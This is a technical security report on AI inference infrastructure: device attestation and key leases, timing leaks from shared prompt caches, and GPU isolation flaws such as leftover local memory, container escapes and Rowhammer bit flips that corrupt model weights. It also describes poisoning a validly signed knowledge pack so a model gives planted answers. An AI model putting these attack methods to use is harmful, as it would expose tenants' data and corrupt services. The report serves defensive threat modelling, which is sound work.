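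Microsoft treats the system that built a component as another runtime to check, and traces the chain of evidence back to hardware that the verifier accepts. The audio design is weaker here because the server suggested for signing models also checks the quotes and releases the disk keys. An intruder who controlled that server could approve a malicious model and unlock the sensors that run it. Moving model signing to a separate system would reduce this risk.

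Server operators also use attestation to control the release of keys. In an NVIDIA reference architecture, a model arrives encrypted on a customer's servers, and a protected virtual machine can read the weights only after a key service has checked the machine's attestation evidence. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), a virtual machine's disk stays locked if any measured part of its start-up software has changed.

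An out-of-date file can also have a valid signature. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested this on a Raspberry Pi 5 running a language model offline. The model answered questions from signed bundles of documents called "knowledge packs". Checking only signatures and hashes let through six of nine attacks on the update process. A stricter check rejected those six by also examining the version number, expiry date, revoked keys and compatibility with the installed software.

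The first version of the stricter check was also flawed, because it accepted a signature from any known key but checked only the key named in the pack for revocation. An attacker with a revoked key could sign a pack, name the current key and pass both checks. The researchers fixed this by using the named key to verify the signature as well. Verification took about 4.5 milliseconds, so speed is not a reason to omit it.

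Version checks also matter for the audio sensor because its operator wants the option of returning to an earlier model if a new one is faulty. If the sensor accepts any correctly signed old model, an attacker can reinstall one with a known weakness. The operator can avoid this by re-signing the earlier model under a higher version number.

### Leases and disconnected devices

A device can change after it passes its checks, so Microsoft treats the release of keys and data as a renewable lease. The lease ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. The audio design recommends periodic attestation but does not describe a lease on the disk key.

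Suppose a sensor renews its lease every 6 hours and each lease lasts 24 hours. If the operator bans the sensor just after a renewal, it can keep working for almost 24 hours. If the network fails just before a renewal, the sensor has about 18 hours left before it must stop. A shorter lease limits how long a stolen sensor can keep working, but it also reduces how long a legitimate one can work through an outage.

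The renewal also has to collect new evidence. *RFC 9334*, an IETF attestation architecture, warns that a device may have produced the values in its evidence long before signing them. If the sensor signs its boot measurements again with a new challenge, the signature is fresh, but the measurements still date from start-up and may not reveal malware that got in later.

The device also needs a reliable clock to enforce an expiry date by itself, but the IETF notes that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own. An attacker who can turn back the device's clock may be able to extend the lease.

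Revocation is difficult too. When a sensor connects, the audio design's server checks whether its certificate has been revoked, but it uses a "soft-fail" rule, which usually means accepting a certificate when its current status is unavailable. This keeps legitimate sensors working during a fault, but it could also admit a stolen one. Operators can block a sensor directly with an emergency ban, though this has no effect on a device that never reconnects.

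Where the disk key is kept largely determines what a disconnected device can do.

| Place of the disk key | Restart without a network | Effect of a ban after theft |
|---|---|---|
| One-time programmable memory on the device | Possible | None while the device is offline |
| TPM, released only if the measurements match | Possible | None while the device is offline |
| Server, released after attestation | Impossible | The disk stays locked after the next restart |

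Raspberry Pi's *Security architecture* describes the first arrangement. The second is called sealing. *PRA-TLS* (2026) explains that the TPM releases the secret only when the machine's measurements match the expected ones. Either arrangement would let an unmodified sensor restart during an outage, but a thief who took the whole device without changing its software could also restart it.

The audio design uses the third arrangement, so a sensor that loses power during a 4G outage cannot open its disk until the network returns. The countermeasure against information disclosure has therefore created a new way to deny service, because a jammer could keep the sensor out of action. The list of threats to the sensor itself includes only overloading it. The team would find the jamming threat more easily by following the key across all three domains than by analysing each one alone.

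Microsoft says disconnected devices must verify components and enforce rules locally, and should postpone risky operations if the hardware cannot protect them or provide acceptable evidence. One compromise for the sensor is to encrypt the model with a key sealed in the TPM and the old recordings with a key kept on the server. The sensor could then classify new sounds after a restart without exposing the recordings.

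### What a successful check cannot show

Even trustworthy evidence that the right model is on the disk does not prove that the device used it for a later decision. Oesch and colleagues also note that measuring a device's main processor gives no information about a separate chip that may run the model.

Attestation and provenance cannot rule out a backdoor in an approved model, because if the manufacturer unknowingly trains one into it, the model still has a valid signature and an accurate build record.

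Feretzakis and Papaspyridis demonstrated the same problem with documents. They chose 30 questions that their model had answered correctly, added five false passages per question to a knowledge pack, and signed the pack with the publisher's valid key. The pack passed every check. The model then answered none of the 30 correctly and gave the planted answer to 14. Thirteen of the 14 planted answers also passed the later checks on whether the retrieved text was relevant and supported the answer.

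A permitted action can also be harmful. A sensor might have permission to unlock emergency exits when it hears a fire alarm, and a burglar could play a recording of one. Microsoft acknowledges that fixed limits outside the model, like the rule for the expenses system, do not make every permitted action safe. For serious actions, it also calls for independent approval, a physical interlock or a fail-safe. The building could require a smoke detector to confirm the alarm, and have a manual release so that people can still get out if either device fails.

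## Tenants sharing a prompt cache

Prefix caching reuses the KV cache for prompts that begin with the same words, so later answers start sooner. If several tenants share the cache, one can find out what another has sent by timing its own answers.

### How prefix caching works

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a design page for the inference engine, describes what happens to a new prompt:

1. The engine splits the prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens.
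2. It computes a key for each block by hashing the block's tokens together with the previous block's key.
3. It looks up the keys in order and reuses the stored results until it reaches a block it cannot find.
4. It computes the rest of the prompt and stores each full block under its key.

The second step, as a formula, is:

key of this block = hash(key of the previous block, tokens in this block)

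These keys are labels for finding blocks, not the "keys and values" that the model computes. Because each key depends on the one before, a block matches only if all the text before it matches too. If two prompts of 2,000 tokens first differ at token 1,990, the first 124 of their 125 blocks match, but if they first differ at token 5, no blocks match.

The time saved is easy to measure. *Governing the KV Cache* reports that, on an Nvidia A100 processor, the first token of an answer took 149.6 milliseconds to arrive when the prompt's 2,119-token opening was new, and 32.8 milliseconds when it was in the cache.

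### How speed discloses a prompt

By default, the cache key doesn't identify the tenant. Suppose two law firms use the same server, and one has obtained a draft merger agreement. It can check whether the other firm is working on the deal by submitting the draft as an ordinary request from its own valid account and timing the answer. A fast answer means that somebody has recently sent the same text.

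In a data flow diagram that shows the cache as a separate data store, the engine writes to the store for one tenant and reads from it for another, so the boundary between tenants runs through the store. The threat is information disclosure from the cache, but the information reaches the attacker through the normal flow of answers, and the text of those answers is harmless. A team that labels this flow "answer text" will probably miss the leak. The label should include the answer's timing and any usage figures, because some providers report how many tokens came from the cache, and an attacker can use that count instead of measuring response time.

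### The first attacks

In September 2024, *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* identified the shared KV cache as a source of leaks. The attack guessed a prompt token by token and timed the response to each guess, using about 113 requests per token. In *I Know What You Asked*, presented at the NDSS security conference, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used the order in which requests were answered. The engine SGLang could serve the waiting request with the longest match in the cache first, so a correct guess was answered ahead of the others. In tests with a 13-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded in 99 per cent of cases on average when the attacker knew the prompt's template, and in 95 per cent without any background knowledge. With the template, 60 requests were enough to recover a person's gender, age, weight and height.

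Engines have since become harder to attack this way. Recent versions of vLLM no longer allow blocks of one token, so an attacker has to guess 16 tokens at once, which gives about 10⁸³ possibilities with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. But *Governing the KV Cache* points out that this protects only free text. If a bank's prompts all follow one template and differ only in an eight-digit account number, there are at most 100 million possibilities, and checking whether a particular customer's number is in the cache takes a single request.

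Providers responded by separating their customers' caches. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates them by organisation and Anthropic by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. vLLM added an option to separate caches after the flaw was published as CVE-2025-46570, but it still shares the cache by default.

### Where the saved time goes

Separate caches lose the savings from text that tenants have in common, so researchers have looked for ways to keep one cache and hide its effects. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) show why the obvious fix, delaying a fast answer until a slow one would have been ready, does not work.

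An engine works in steps, taking requests in order of arrival. Each step processes a limited number of tokens, 2,048 by default on the main hardware tested, and the next step starts as soon as it ends. If ten requests are waiting behind one that needs 70 milliseconds of work, and the cache makes that work unnecessary, each of the ten finishes 70 milliseconds sooner.

An attacker can therefore send a probe containing the text in question, along with "listeners", Sun and Xiao's term for short requests that contain unrelated text. If the text was in the cache, the listeners finish early, however long the provider delays the answer to the probe. On an idle vLLM server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 listeners behind the probe finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

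The steps can also magnify a small saving, because a few tokens can determine whether a request fits into one step or has to wait for the next. A match of only 16 tokens moved seven of eight suitably sized listeners forward by a whole step, or about 160 milliseconds.

### How much one probe reveals

Sun and Xiao measure success by the attacker's advantage:

advantage = P(answers "cached" if the text is cached) − P(answers "cached" if it is not)

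An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. An attacker who recognises 99 per cent of cached texts and mistakes 1 per cent of uncached texts for cached ones has an advantage of 0.98.

For the 16-token match, the probe's own response time gave an advantage of 0.07, compared with 0.987 from the listeners. The researchers then added other tenants' traffic by replaying a 2023 record of conversations on Microsoft's Azure service. With the server at up to half its capacity, a single probe identified texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98. In an earlier run, a flaw in how the listeners were arranged had reduced the advantage on the shortest texts to as low as 0.50. The researchers corrected the flaw, reran the experiment, and then repeated it with every setting frozen, which makes it unlikely that they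 tuned the attack to one set of results.

Positive answers can be unreliable even when the attack has a high advantage. If the attacker tests a thousand documents and only one is in the cache, a few false alarms can outnumber the real match. The attack is therefore most useful to someone with a short list of documents they suspect are cached. Sun and Xiao calculate that a positive answer would be right at least 62 per cent of the time if one candidate in 100 were cached, but could be right as little as 14 per cent of the time if one in 1,000 were.

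They tested such a case with an assistant that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question, and tried to work out which of four passages the assistant had retrieved first. The guess was right 97 per cent of the time on an idle server and 85 per cent at half load, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Although the passages were public, knowing which one the assistant had retrieved revealed what the private question was about.

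The attack can only confirm that somebody sent a text the attacker already has, and it doesn't identify the sender. The attacker's requests also have to arrive in a short burst that other traffic rarely interrupts. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the server had already deleted the victim's blocks to make room. Hardware and routing also affect how well the attack works, as the results for 1,024-token texts show.

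| Set-up | Advantage of one probe at a quarter to half load |
|---|---|
| One server | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Two servers, with requests sent to the one holding the matching text | 0.87 to 0.88 |
| Four servers, with the same routing | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Four servers, with requests sent to each in turn | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Two servers with steps four times as large | 0.14 to 0.45 |

Sending requests to each server in turn is a simple defence, but it makes honest tenants miss the cache as often as an attacker does, and the attacker can still probe every server. Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial service, so nobody outside the providers knows which row of the table is closest to a real service.

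### What tenants can gain without a leak

A better defence might still keep the savings and hide the matches. Sun and Xiao prove a limit on how far any such defence can go. Let ε be the largest advantage that the provider is willing to allow an attacker with one probe. Suppose k other accounts have sent a certain text, and let R be the range of possible benefits to a tenant, such as the longest time it would wait for an answer before giving up. Then:

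average gain from the others' copies of the text ≤ R × k × ε

For example, if a tenant gives up after 10 seconds, five other accounts have sent the text, and the provider allows an advantage of 0.001, the tenant's answers can arrive at most 10 × 5 × 0.001 = 0.05 seconds (50 milliseconds) sooner on average. That is less than the 68 milliseconds that a single 1,024-token match saved. If the provider allows no leakage, the tenant gains no speed.

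The proof replaces the text with random words in one account after another. Each replacement changes what the tenant observes by at most ε, since an attacker could use any larger change to detect the text. After k replacements, no other account has the text, so the tenant gains nothing from sharing. The total benefit of sharing is therefore at most kε.

The bound applies to tenants that stay within ordinary rate limits, and it is weak for very popular text. With a thousand accounts in the same example, it would allow a gain of 10 seconds, which is no restriction. But it rules out a cache that makes a tenant's answers noticeably faster because one other customer used the text, while hiding that use.

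A provider could still keep the savings for itself by simulating a server on which tenants share nothing and releasing every answer at the simulated time. The processor would be idle while the simulated server did the skipped work, which saves some energy. However, the provider knows only roughly how long that work would have taken, so it has to add a margin to every step that might contain a match. In Sun and Xiao's illustration of a fully loaded server, these margins used up the saving from one 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds. This approach could suit a provider that cares more about energy than capacity, but its tenants would have no reason to want it.

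### Salts, selective sharing and noise

The most reliable defence is to put the tenant's identity into the cache keys. vLLM lets each request include a salt, an extra value that goes into the hash of the first block. Since every later key depends on the first, two requests with different salts never match. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes computing the salt from the account's identifier and a secret that only the server knows. This computation took about 1.3 microseconds per request.

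Salting slows responses mainly because tenants can no longer share cache entries. vLLM's design page says that salting protects tenants "without compromising performance", but the effect on performance depends on how much text the tenants' prompts have in common. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2 to 9 per cent with a 13-billion-weight model and by 8 to 39 per cent with a 70-billion-weight one.

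One compromise is to add the salt only after the shared template, so that tenants reuse the instructions but not each other's questions. *Governing the KV Cache* estimates by extrapolation that this would keep 93 per cent of the time saved by full sharing for a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones. vLLM does not support this, because its salt can only go at the start of the prompt. Sun and Xiao add that an attacker could still detect that someone had used the template, which is harmless if the template is published but not if it is confidential.

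Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, is designed to share only harmless text. Every new block starts as private. Simple rules and then a small language model check it for personal information, and the main model checks doubtful cases. SafeKV then shares the blocks that pass. In tests, attackers' attempts to distinguish sensitive matches failed more than 94 per cent of the time on average, and throughput was up to 2.66 times that of the separated caches used for comparison.

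A detector may not be able to tell from the text alone whether a block is harmless. A draft merger agreement might contain no personal details, and a Wikipedia passage would certainly pass, yet both can reveal what a tenant is doing. SafeKV also withdraws blocks that show suspicious patterns of use, but the paper inconsistently describes the warning sign as an unusually wide spread of accounts using a block in one place and an unusually narrow spread in another. In either case, an attacker who needs only one probe gets the answer before the pattern appears.

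CacheSolidarity records which tenant created each block, regardless of what the text means. The first time another tenant reuses a block, the system allows it but flags the block. After that, a tenant can reuse the blocks that follow the flagged one only if that tenant created them. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70 per cent more reuse and 30 per cent lower latency than with separate caches.

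They acknowledge that the system does not protect a prompt's first block or stop an attacker whose first guess is correct. They consider both cases rare, and estimate that on average 3.24 per cent of the prompts in their datasets were recoverable at the first attempt. That assessment is reasonable for an attacker who has to guess names and dates, but the law firm already has the draft agreement and needs only one attempt. Sun and Xiao detected the first match with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags also leaked information because they changed how much of a later probe matched, and reading them gave an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

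Adding random delays does not require changing the cache. *Governing the KV Cache* tested noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and the success rate of its version of Wu and colleagues' attack fell from 100 per cent to 0.3 per cent according to one table, or 0.5 per cent according to the text. But this was a simulation in which a match saved 45 milliseconds, and the paper measured a saving of 117 milliseconds on real hardware. The noise also had no effect on another simulated attack, and the paper uses salting as its main protection.

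Sun and Xiao applied the same noise to their recordings from an idle server. For matches of 1,024 tokens or more, the attacker's advantage stayed at about 0.99, because the attacker can average the noise over many listeners. Reducing it to 0.1 required random delays averaging 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, depending on the match length and the attacker's set-up. A provider would do better to switch off sharing than to delay answers this much.

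Padding only the fast answers does not affect the listeners, whose advantage was 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. Chu and colleagues had already objected to padding because some uncached requests are very slow. To imitate them convincingly, a provider would have to make many cached requests very slow too, losing most of the benefit of caching.

### Whether a busy server hides the signal

Two months before Sun and Xiao's paper, *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) suggested that the timing signal largely disappears under load. Abu Bakar added artificial traffic to a vLLM server that was already serving real users. Two extra clients reduced Cohen's d (the difference between the average cached and uncached times, divided by their typical spread) from 0.78 to 0.21.

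Another of the study's experiments measured how often a cached probe returned faster than an uncached one in randomly chosen pairs, where chance would give 0.5. The figure was 0.650 with only normal traffic and fell to 0.531 when the extra requests overlapped with the probe about 61 per cent of the time. It rose to 0.574 when they overlapped almost constantly, perhaps because steady traffic disturbs a comparison less than bursts do. The loss of signal also appeared on a vLLM server spread over two processors, but tests with SGLang were inconclusive.

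These findings do not conflict with Sun and Xiao's. Abu Bakar timed the probe itself, and Sun and Xiao also found that measurement nearly useless under load. For a 1,024-token text at a quarter to half of capacity, it gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. Their listeners work better because the attacker counts the steps in which the listeners finish, so step duration and queue length matter much less. Abu Bakar's result therefore applies to a weaker attacker. It is still unclear how well listeners work on live services, since Sun and Xiao replayed recorded traffic on their own machines and nobody has published a test of listeners on a server like Abu Bakar's.

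Abu Bakar warns against treating contention as a defence, because an attacker can repeat the probe or wait for traffic to drop. CacheSolidarity comes close to doing this, because it includes a component that switches protection off when cached and uncached requests take similar times, and listeners may still work in those conditions. The same mistake could affect severity scores. The low CVSS score that Moia and colleagues gave this threat rests partly on the assumption that success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, which is hard to justify for a server at half load.

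### Customers behind one reseller's account

A per-account salt protects tenants only if each tenant has its own account. Many people reach a model through a reseller or gateway, which forwards their requests to a provider and pays the bill. The provider may see thousands of these customers as a single account, in which case they all share one salt.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this with OpenRouter, a gateway to many models. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept each account's cache separate when Fahey used them directly. But prompts sent from one OpenRouter account through OpenRouter's default credentials produced cache matches for another account at all three providers. This happened every time at Groq and in 4.8 per cent of tests at OpenAI. The prompts were long strings of random letters, so coincidence was not a plausible explanation. The leak disappeared when each customer supplied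 their own provider key.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source gateways with OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave customers separate provider credentials by default, and all five let one customer detect another's text when they shared a credential. On OpenRouter, the researchers found matches between accounts for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested, and those 12 carried about a third of the eligible traffic. They mostly used the reported number of cached tokens, which network delays and busy servers do not affect. On one route, they also recovered eight consecutive positions of a secret they had planted, so a precise count can sometimes reveal text the attacker did not have.

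A large reseller cannot solve this by buying more accounts, because Anthropic allows only 100 workspaces per organisation. A reseller with 101 customers must put at least two of them in the same workspace. It can instead pass each customer's identity to the provider's cache. Sun and colleagues stress that the identity must be preserved on every route a request might take, including retries and a second gateway behind the first. In one of their tests, an inner gateway overwrote the identity that an outer one had added, and the leak returned. Letting customers share the cache for the public part of the prompt and separating them after it raised the modelled cost by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent.

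### The entry in the threat register

A provider could record the threat as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Information disclosure from the prompt cache. A customer learns whether another customer recently sent a given text, from cached-token counts or from the timing of any request. |
| Assumption | All users of one account trust each other. This is false for resellers, and may be false for a company's departments. |
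| Countermeasure | The server adds a secret salt for each group of users who trust each other. For a reseller's account, it computes the salt from the account and a customer identifier that the reseller sends with every request. |
| Test | Two test customers of the same reseller send the same new text. The second must see no cached tokens, and the timing of its other requests must not change. Repeat for every route and after every change of gateway. |
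| Status | Mitigated for direct accounts whose users trust each other. Open for any reseller that does not send identifiers. |

If a reseller sends no identifiers, the provider can turn off caching for that account or leave the risk with the reseller. A provider that leaves the risk with the reseller should say so in writing, because the reseller may well believe that the provider already isolates customers from one another. *What a local model server keeps of its users' prompts* covers the same signal on a machine shared by a household or office.

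The customer identifier needs its own entry under spoofing. If customers could set it, one could enter a competitor's identifier and search the competitor's part of the cache. The reseller therefore has to derive the identifier from the customer's login and discard any value sent with the request.

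## Tenants sharing a graphics processor

Giving each tenant its own inference engine removes the shared prompt cache, but the engines may still run on the same graphics processor (GPU). Suppose a small cloud company rents four customers a server with one Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Each customer's programs run in a container, which has its own files and settings but shares the host's operating system. The programs take turns on the GPU, and their data stays in its memory between turns.

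The diagram of this server should show the GPU's memories as data stores shared by several tenants, and the software that connects the containers to the GPU as a process with administrator rights. A single box for the GPU is too coarse, since researchers have found a serious flaw at each of these points.

### Information disclosure: data left in local memory

Besides its main memory, a GPU has a small, fast "local memory" in each compute unit, where programs keep numbers they will soon need again. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear local memory between programs. Anyone allowed to run a program on the GPU could read what the previous program had left there, even from another container. Google found the same flaw in some Imagination GPUs. Nvidia and Arm said their devices were not affected.

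The main test used an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each. The attacker could therefore copy about 5.5 megabytes at a time. The victim was using llama.cpp to chat with a model of 7 billion weights. The model had about 33 layers, so each query leaked about 181 megabytes.

That is only a small part of the model, but the leaked weights were enough to identify which public model the victim was using, and the attacker could then download the rest. The input to the model's last layer is only about 4 kilobytes, so it all fits in local memory. With a copy of that input and the public weights, the attacker could run the last layer and read the model's answer to the victim, apart from an occasional missing, repeated or wrong word. To keep the demonstration simple, the researchers had replaced one of llama.cpp's routines with a more typical one. They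 say a more complex calculation would work against the original.

The GPU should clear local memory as part of finishing each program. One set of AMD drivers used a separate program to clear it, so an attacker's program could run before the memory was cleared. By January 2024, Apple had fixed its newest chips and Qualcomm had fixed some of its devices, while AMD was still considering what to do. An operator without a patch could add the clearing step to every GPU program, but this is difficult because the code is often deep inside libraries. Nothing logs reads of leftover data, so the threat register also needs an entry under repudiation.

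The cloud company's A6000 does not have this flaw, but researchers have since found another way to read other tenants' data on it, starting with tampering.

### Elevation of privilege: a container that takes over the host

The Nvidia Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with administrator rights. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, published in July 2025, describes a flaw in which this helper inherited settings from the tenant's container. One of those settings could make the helper load code supplied by the tenant, which gave that tenant full control of the host and access to the data and models of every other tenant on it. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a CVSS score of 9.0.

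The attack required a vulnerable version of the toolkit (up to 1.17.7) and a tenant who could run their own container, but not a particular GPU. Wiz points out that the host's exposure to the internet made no difference, because the attack arrived inside the container. STRIDE can find this kind of threat if the diagram shows the container's settings flowing into the helper, since a tenant controls the settings and the helper has administrator rights.

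Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8, and operators who could not upgrade could switch off the feature that caused it. As of 18 July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw, according to its assessment in MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-23266*.

Wiz had reported a similar escape from the same toolkit in 2024, and another flaw followed in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes it as a race condition, in which an attacker changes something after the toolkit checks it but before it is used. Version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722* (2026), it has a CVSS score of 8.5 and an attacker needs only an ordinary user's privileges, though success depends on favourable conditions. OffSeq, which tracks software flaws, listed no reported attacks as of 13 November. Upgrading is necessary, but after three such flaws in three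 years, operators should also plan for another.

Attackers can also get in through GPU drivers. On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud, the operator of South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed a breach that began with a flaw in an Nvidia driver. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, the attacker reached a container, and malicious code was later found on some hypervisors, the programs that keep customers' virtual machines apart. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) dates the first attempt to 29 November. NHN Cloud had not confirmed any theft of personal data. It also had not said which flaw the attacker used, so other operators could not yet tell whether their updates would have stopped the attack.

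### Tampering: one changed bit in a model

Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. Reading one row repeatedly in quick succession can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a bit there changes. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter memory it has no permission to write to. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card.

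Researchers tested four memory banks on an Nvidia A6000 that two tenants took turns using, and found eight bits they could flip. They found none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. The attack also needed error correction to be off and a memory manager that immediately reused freed space, so that the attacker could place the victim's model on a bit that could be flipped.

The damage depends on which bit changes. The models used 16-bit weights, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction:

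weight = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. Changing the first of those bits gives 11110, or 30, which makes the weight 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Changing the last bit of the fraction would only turn 0.5 into about 0.5005.

The researchers tried four of the flips on five image-recognition models. Two flips changed the first exponent bit and cut every model's accuracy to 0.12 per cent or less. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26 to 0.02 per cent. The other two flips changed the fraction and barely affected accuracy. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, but one of the damaging flips needed only eight attempts on average to remove more than 99 per cent of the original accuracy.

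Comparing the model file's hash before each start would not detect changes to the weights in memory, because the file on disk stays the same. The operator could periodically check the weights in memory or test the running model with known inputs.

The main fix in 2025 was error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000, ECC can correct one wrong bit in each 16-byte group and detect two. Switching it on used about 6.5 per cent of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Nvidia recommended ECC, and this overhead would have been reasonable if ECC had fixed the problem completely.

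### How the bit flips became worse in 2026

Two later attacks by researchers at the same university, Toronto, went further.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000 | Result without ECC | Result with ECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruins another tenant's model | Blocked |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Reads and changes other programs' GPU memory; takes over the host | Blocked |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Takes over the host in about a minute | Crashes the GPU about once an hour; takes over the host after four days of preparation |

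Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, attacked the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. The attacker's program flipped a bit in its own table and gained access to all of the GPU's memory. It could then steal encryption keys and language model weights, or change the code that models share. From there it took over the host. Tampering can therefore lead to information disclosure and elevation of privilege, so the register should link all three entries. The researchers also found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

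In August, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC was not a complete fix. Earlier attacks read the rows next to the target no more often than the decoy rows that divert the chip's built-in protection. GPUThor reads the neighbouring rows more often than the decoys, and flips so many bits that some fall in the same 16-byte group.

Two wrong bits in a group crash every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset. The attack caused this about once an hour on the A6000. If each repair takes 0.3 hours, as one study of cloud systems found, the server would be unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. The GPU also reports itself as defective after nine such errors in one bank, which the attack took 18 hours to cause.

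Three wrong bits can be worse, because ECC may treat them as a single-bit error and flip a fourth bit, and programs then keep running on the corrupted data. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues found one such error in four banks and used it to take over the host. The card has about 384 banks, so an attacker would have more places to look.

The GPUThor team could test the takeover with ECC enabled only on its own A6000, because it rented the other three cards from a provider that did not let customers enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* therefore overstates the result when it reports that the takeover works with ECC enabled on all four card models tested. The A6000 test also had a single tenant, which makes the memory layout easier to predict. The crashes are a more immediate concern for the cloud company because they affect everyone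 on the card.

Nvidia's updated advice is to combine ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research. Nvidia says this can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. It does block the version of the takeover that uses two-bit errors, which Lin and colleagues demonstrated only with the IOMMU off, but the three-bit version worked with the IOMMU on.

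Nvidia also tells operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. This is worthwhile, but the A6000's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and three-bit errors do not trigger the repair process that would reveal a two-bit error. A fuller fix needs stronger error correction or better protection built into the memory. GPUThor found no bit flips on the cards it tested with HBM (a type of memory used in server GPUs), GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory, which is encouraging, though better attack patterns might change the result.

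### Denial of service: correct answers that arrive too late

Programs competing for a device's processors can also cause problems when the device has only one owner. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, tested this in April on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super, which has both a GPU and a general-purpose processor (CPU). Swami assumed a medical device that needs an answer ten times a second, so each answer had to arrive within 100 milliseconds.

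Swami ran the same image-recognition model on the GPU and on the CPU, then added other work. The combined load kept the CPU 75 per cent busy, filled half the memory, wrote to disk and maintained four Bluetooth connections.

| Load | GPU, average | CPU, average | CPU, time within which 99 per cent of answers arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 ms | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU 25 per cent busy | About 10.6 ms | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
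| CPU 75 per cent busy | About 10.6 ms | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| Combined | 10.6 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The CPU missed some deadlines even when the extra load was only 25 per cent, although its average response time looked safe. The GPU produced 99 per cent of its answers in under 11 milliseconds in every condition shown. The model's answers barely changed on either processor, so both would have passed an accuracy test.

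The experiment does not show that GPUs are always steadier. The two versions used different software and numerical precision, and only the GPU's time included preparing the image. Swami also used general photographs, with no medical device or attacker. But the main finding doesn't depend on the comparison, because it rests on the CPU version, which gave correct answers too late.

A team using STRIDE asks whether other work could delay the model, and the register should include the deadline so that testers can measure against it. Swami proposes that a device pass only if its outputs stay stable and 99 per cent of its answers arrive on time under realistic load. At ten answers a second, the remaining 1 per cent amounts to 360 late answers an hour, and a manufacturer would have to decide whether the device could tolerate them.

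### Which boundaries help

The cloud company could separate its customers in several ways. The table shows how each boundary affects the four original failures, assuming it works as designed.

| Boundary | Data left in local memory | Container escape | Bit flips in another tenant's model | Late answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Helps only with limits on processor use | Little extra |
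| A virtual machine for each tenant, with a shared GPU | Probably stopped if the GPU is partitioned | Stays inside the attacker's virtual machine | Untested | Helps only with reserved processor time | Another operating system for each tenant |
| Hardware partitions of the GPU | Should be stopped | Not stopped | Should be stopped | Does not protect work on the CPU | A suitable GPU; unused partitions may sit idle |
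| Confidential computing | Stopped between tenants | Stays inside the attacker's virtual machine | Should be stopped | Not stopped | A whole GPU for each tenant |
| One machine for each tenant | Stopped between tenants | Cannot reach another tenant's machine | Stopped between tenants | Stops delays caused by other tenants only | A whole machine for each tenant |

Wiz advises against relying on containers as the only barrier between tenants and recommends adding a stronger one, such as virtual machines. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so a tenant who escapes from a container still has to get through the hypervisor. NHN Cloud's breach shows that this can happen.

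Separate virtual machines do not necessarily keep tenants apart inside the GPU. Trail of Bits thought that software that divides a GPU among virtual machines, such as Nvidia's vGPU, probably prevented the local-memory leak, but had no conclusive evidence. The GPUBreach researchers did not test such software. It also needs its own updates. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU driver and vGPU software on 30 September, including a critical one in vGPU.

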